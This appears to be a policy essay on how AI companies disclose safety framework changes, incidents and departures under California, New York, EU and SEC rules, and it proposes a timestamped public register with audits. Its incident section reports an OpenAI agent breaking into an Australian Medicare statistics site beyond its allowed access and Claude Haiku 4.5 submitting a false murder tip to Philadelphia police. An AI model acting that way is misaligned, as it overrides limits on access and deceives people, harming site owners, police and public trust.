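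Protection from retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. David Robinson would probably have qualified at OpenAI, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training at Anthropic, probably would not. The protection applies to disclosures made to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so the three researchers OpenAI dismissed could not have relied on it for what they told METR.

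### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Like California, New York will require published frameworks and transparency reports.

The largest difference is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). According to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company that takes six weeks to decide this could still report on time. The required fields listed by IRMI, a publisher of insurance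 research, include the date of the incident but not the date the company first suspected it. If reports included both dates, regulators could see how long the company took to decide.

The final act also lacks third-party audits and whistleblower protections, which lawmakers removed from earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules. If its powers extend that far, the office could add a field for the date of first suspicion without a new law.

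### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, but Meta declined to sign it.

The code's chapter on safety and security has better rules on dates than either state law. Each time a company updates its framework, it must record the version number, the date, and how and why the text changed, and send the full version to the EU's AI Office within five business days. It must also send the office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the European market, though the office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company supplies an interim report.

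The time allowed for a first report of a serious incident depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code also asks for outside evaluations in many cases. The AI Office receives the documents, but companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The office might therefore be able to tell whether a company changed a threshold before or after a failed test, but a journalist could not.

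### US securities law and the head of safety

Companies with publicly traded shares must report certain events, including some departures, to the SEC on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. The departure rule covers directors, the chief executive, the president, the heads of finance, accounting and operations, and the "named executive officers", who are essentially the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other highest-paid executives. The four days start when the person gives notice, so investors learn of the decision before the person's last day at work.

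A listed company must report the departure of its head of safety only if that person is one of its best-paid executives. The same condition would have applied to Johannes Heidecke's departure from OpenAI if the company had been listed in July 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has long been subject to these reporting rules, but it would not normally have to report the departure of Google DeepMind's safety lead. Companies also don't have to explain why an executive left. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, however, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote about it.

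A lesser-known part of the same form is a better model for usage policies. A company that amends the ethics code for its top officers, or exempts one of them from it, must disclose the change and its date within four business days. Purely technical edits don't have to be disclosed. A similar rule for AI companies would require them to disclose exceptions for particular customers, such as the exceptions Anthropic reserves the right to arrange with governments, but not changes to a language menu.

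The duty to report cyberattacks is less useful here. Listed companies must disclose a material attack on their own information systems within four business days of deciding that it is material. When a company's AI agent breaks into someone else's system, that duty generally falls on the victim, if it is listed.

A company selling shares to the public for the first time has to publish a prospectus that sets out the main risks, and can be liable for leaving out something important. Anthropic's case shows why this is useful. In an amended version of its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, a fact about the whole company that a safety report on a single model did not include. But a company does not have to say in its prospectus when it reached such a conclusion, and investors do not get a dated list of changes to its safety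 rules.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

Congress had passed no law overriding these state rules by early December 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the bill would have required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year while suspending state laws on AI development. This exchange could have helped or hurt people who use dates as evidence, depending on how much of each audit the companies had to publish.

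President Trump had warned states against regulating AI, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly doing so. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the differences between states to outlast November's elections but thought a federal standard was possible. New York has prepared for one by letting its new office accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

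The White House also has a voluntary agreement with AI companies, signed on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", and ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) describes it as the companies agreeing to police themselves.

### Two incidents that took almost three months to report

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved data that was not public. The agent was running inside the company without the usual safeguards. OpenAI told the government it had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it filled in a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved murder and claimed to have seen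 someone matching a description.

| | OpenAI and the Medicare site | Anthropic and the police form |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company knew | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Company told the agency | 10 September | 7 October |
| Days before the company knew | At most 54 | 72 |
| Days from knowing to telling | At least 29 | 9 |
| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

The totals are almost the same, and officials responded to them similarly. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Philadelphia's police called the delay of more than two months in their case "unacceptable".

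But the time a company takes to discover an incident and the time it then takes to report it are evidence of different things. Slow discovery mainly shows how well the company monitors its models, which depends on its competence and how much it spends on monitoring. The reporting delay reveals most about priorities, because the company already knows about the incident and is choosing to wait. Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to discover its incident but, once it knew, told the agency at least 20 days faster. It therefore did better on the more revealing measure, although nine days is still slow for a short message to the police.

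Some of OpenAI's 29 days may be excusable. The company found the incident in a review of billions of test and training runs and may have needed time to check what the agent had done. It was also dealing with the Hugging Face break-in. The public record does not show how OpenAI used the time.

Outsiders can reconstruct the Australian sequence unusually well because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents and the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a timeline, which includes delays that OpenAI did not cause. The company wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI's email. Someone who knew only when that office learned of the breach would have blamed OpenAI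 for those nine days too.

Police in Philadelphia could check the date themselves. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that they found the message in the website's records after Anthropic told them about it. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which made the case public on 9 October, named none of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons to omit names, but without the names readers can't look for an independent record of the date.

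Neither incident seems to have triggered the state laws. Nobody died or was injured, and there is no public evidence that either model was deceiving its developer to escape control. If the laws had applied, Anthropic would have met California's deadline and OpenAI would have missed it. A break-in like the Medicare one might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code, but it is unclear how far the code applies to an internal agent that attacks a server in Australia.

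Other events from 2024 to 2026 show how uneven the coverage is:

| Event | Would a current law give the public a date and a reason? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Yes, within 30 days, in California |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, March 2025 | Google would owe a report at release, in California |
| OpenAI deletes its ban on military use, January 2024 | No |
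| OpenAI pauses and resumes training, autumn 2026 | No |
| OpenAI's head of safety leaves, July 2026 | No |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare site, June 2026 | Probably not |

### A model rule

A rule that filled these gaps could require large developers to file short forms in a public register:

| Event | Deadline | What the company files |
|---|---|---|
| A change to a usage policy or safety framework, or an exception for a customer | 2 working days after the decision | Old and new wording, date of the first formal proposal, decision date, effective date, reason, models affected |
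| A safety test with a threshold | Threshold before testing starts, result within 5 working days | Threshold, version of the model, test dates, result |
| A launch, cancellation, delay or pause | Launch day, or 5 working days after a delay or pause starts and again after it ends | Planned date, safety report, tests failed or unfinished |
| An incident that affects outside people or systems | 72 hours after first suspicion to those affected and the regulator, 30 days to the public | Dates of the incident, first suspicion, confirmation and notice |
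| The departure of a safety leader, or the closure of a safety team | 4 working days after notice or decision | Role, date of notice, last day, who takes over the role's powers |

A disclosure rule would include the date of the first formal proposal because a company could otherwise choose a convenient decision date. For example, it might settle a change informally in March but not hold the meeting to approve it until May. The SEC's 2006 rule on the dates of option grants dealt with a similar problem.

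"Safety leader" also needs a fixed definition, or companies and reporters will argue about it after each departure. At the start of every year, companies could list the posts that count, including any whose holder can delay a launch on safety grounds. If someone loses that power but keeps the job, the company would have to disclose the change too. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to disclose who received the power to review products that Joshua Achiam reportedly lost when it closed his team.

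The regulator would stamp each filing on arrival, which proves when the company sent it but not whether it is true or complete. An independent auditor would therefore pick internal decisions at random from meeting records, software logs and test results, and check that each one appears in the register. If a company leaves out a fraction f of its events and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one omission is:

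1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 30 random checks, an auditor has a 96% chance of catching a company that leaves out a tenth of its events, but only a 45% chance if it leaves out one in 50. A company that hides a single embarrassing decision will usually go undetected. Auditors should therefore also examine every decision in the weeks before a launch, when the temptation to hide something is greatest, and speak to departing safety staff.

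Some filings would contain details that ought to stay secret for a while, such as how a model failed a test on biological weapons. The company can still prove the date of such a filing by running the document through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any text into a short code, and publishing only the code. Changing a single letter would produce a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. When the company later releases the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text existed on the day of the filing. The company should add some random characters to the document first, because outsiders could otherwise guess a short text such as "the model failed" and check the guess against the code.

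A company could cheat by filing codes for two documents, one with a strict threshold and one with a loose threshold, and later releasing whichever suited the result. Numbering the filings and requiring the company to eventually release every document would prevent this.

### How the rule would change one reading

Suppose a company edits the safety framework on its website on 12 May, raising the score a model may reach on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. It launches a model on 15 May, and its head of safety leaves on 29 May. Critics conclude that the company raised the limit so that it could launch the model and that the head of safety left in protest.

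If the company had been under the model rule, outsiders would also have had these entries:

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The company sets the limit for its next model at 20% |
| 20 April | The head of safety gives notice, with 29 May as the last day |
| 4 May | The model scores 26% |
| 6 May | Staff propose a limit of 30%, and the company approves it the same day because it thinks the test exaggerates the danger |

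The critics were right to worry about the limit. Without the register, they knew only that a rule had changed three days before a launch. If that observation has a likelihood ratio of 2, a reader who starts with a 30% estimate that the company puts speed first moves to 46%. With the register, they can see that the company raised the limit two days after the model failed to meet it, without having proposed the change earlier. If 40% of companies that put speed first would do that, compared with 5% of others, the likelihood ratio is 8 and the estimate rises from 30% to 77%.

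This still does not prove the company was wrong about the test. An outsider could look for signs that staff doubted the test before 4 May, or ask whether the company would have questioned it if its model had passed.

The head of safety gave notice on 20 April, so the critics are wrong to treat the departure as a response to the 4 May test result. It might reflect an earlier dispute, but a reader can't count it as additional evidence about the limit. Without the register, a reader who also gave the departure a ratio of 2 would have reached 63%, partly for a bad reason.

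If the company had instead approved the higher limit on 10 March, before it tested the model, the failed test could not have prompted the change. The 12 May date on the website would then show only that the company was slow to publish the change.

### Objections

Most events would cost little to report, though companies would object to the expense. A developer that made 60 filings a year and spent ten hours on each would use 600 hours, about a third of one employee's time, and the rule would apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Detecting incidents is more expensive, as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts suggests, but a company needs to know what its models are doing even if it doesn't have to report it. Auditors would add to the cost, and there may not be enough people who understand both AI development and auditing.

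A worse problem is that a company might search less for incidents. If its deadline starts when it discovers an incident, it can avoid the deadline by not looking, and a company that looks carefully will have more to report. The model rule reduces this problem by requiring the date of the incident to be published alongside the date of first suspicion, which makes a slow search visible, but it doesn't help with incidents that nobody ever finds. Regulators could encourage companies to search by treating incidents they find themselves more leniently than those found by others.

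Trade secrets are a reasonable concern for test methods and unreleased models. Disclosing that testing of a new model has started would also let competitors know when to expect it. SB 53 already allows companies to remove such details from what they publish, as long as they describe the kind of information removed and the reason, and keep the original for five years. Publishing a hash of the document first and the document itself later would protect more of the content and still establish the date. There seems to be less reason to keep the date of a usage policy change secret, since the company has to tell its customers about the new rule anyway.

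Staff have a stronger claim to privacy than companies do. People leave because of illness, family or a quarrel with a colleague, and requiring reasons in a public register would either expose these private matters or encourage polite lies. The model rule therefore requires only the dates, the post and who takes over its powers, and it covers only leaders whose departures would probably become news anyway. Leavers could add a statement, which the company would have no right to edit. In a very small team, even the date of notice might reveal something private, so the regulator could allow exceptions. These would make the register less complete, but the loss seems acceptable because the company's decisions are better evidence of its priorities than its employees' reasons for leaving.

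Stated reasons tend to turn into boilerplate, because a company can describe almost any change as a clarification and its lawyers will prefer a sentence that could apply to every filing. Regulators could instead ask which actions the old wording forbade or required that the new wording does not. For Anthropic's security standard, the answer would have been protecting against theft by certain insiders. A company that answered "none" and then did something the old rule forbade would have made a false statement, which is easier to prove than a bad motive.

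The most serious objection is that companies would make vaguer promises. Critics could show that xAI had missed its honesty threshold because the threshold was a number. They could not have done so if the company had promised only to keep dishonesty "acceptably low".

Better disclosure can encourage companies to make vaguer promises. Suppose a precise promise earns a company 10 units of goodwill, but the company thinks there is a 20% chance that it will break the promise, and it would lose the equivalent of 60 units if exposed. If outsiders notice only half of all breaches, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6, and the precise promise is worth making. If a public register reveals every breach, the expected loss rises to 12, and the company does better to say something vague.

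Trial registries reject vague entries, so researchers have to state what they will measure and when. An AI register could likewise require companies to give a number, a named test and a date for certain dangers, so that they could not gain by omitting these details. This works only for dangers that somebody knows how to measure. OpenAI had no robust way to test long-range autonomy, for example, so a compulsory number for it might be precise but meaningless.

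It would also help if honest revisions had few negative consequences for companies. A company that finds a flaw in its own threshold and changes it before testing the model should face milder consequences than one that changes it after a bad result, and outsiders can tell the two apart only with a register that has reliable dates. Karnofsky described pressure at Anthropic to deny crossing a threshold, and a regulator that punished every revision would create the same pressure at every company it supervised.
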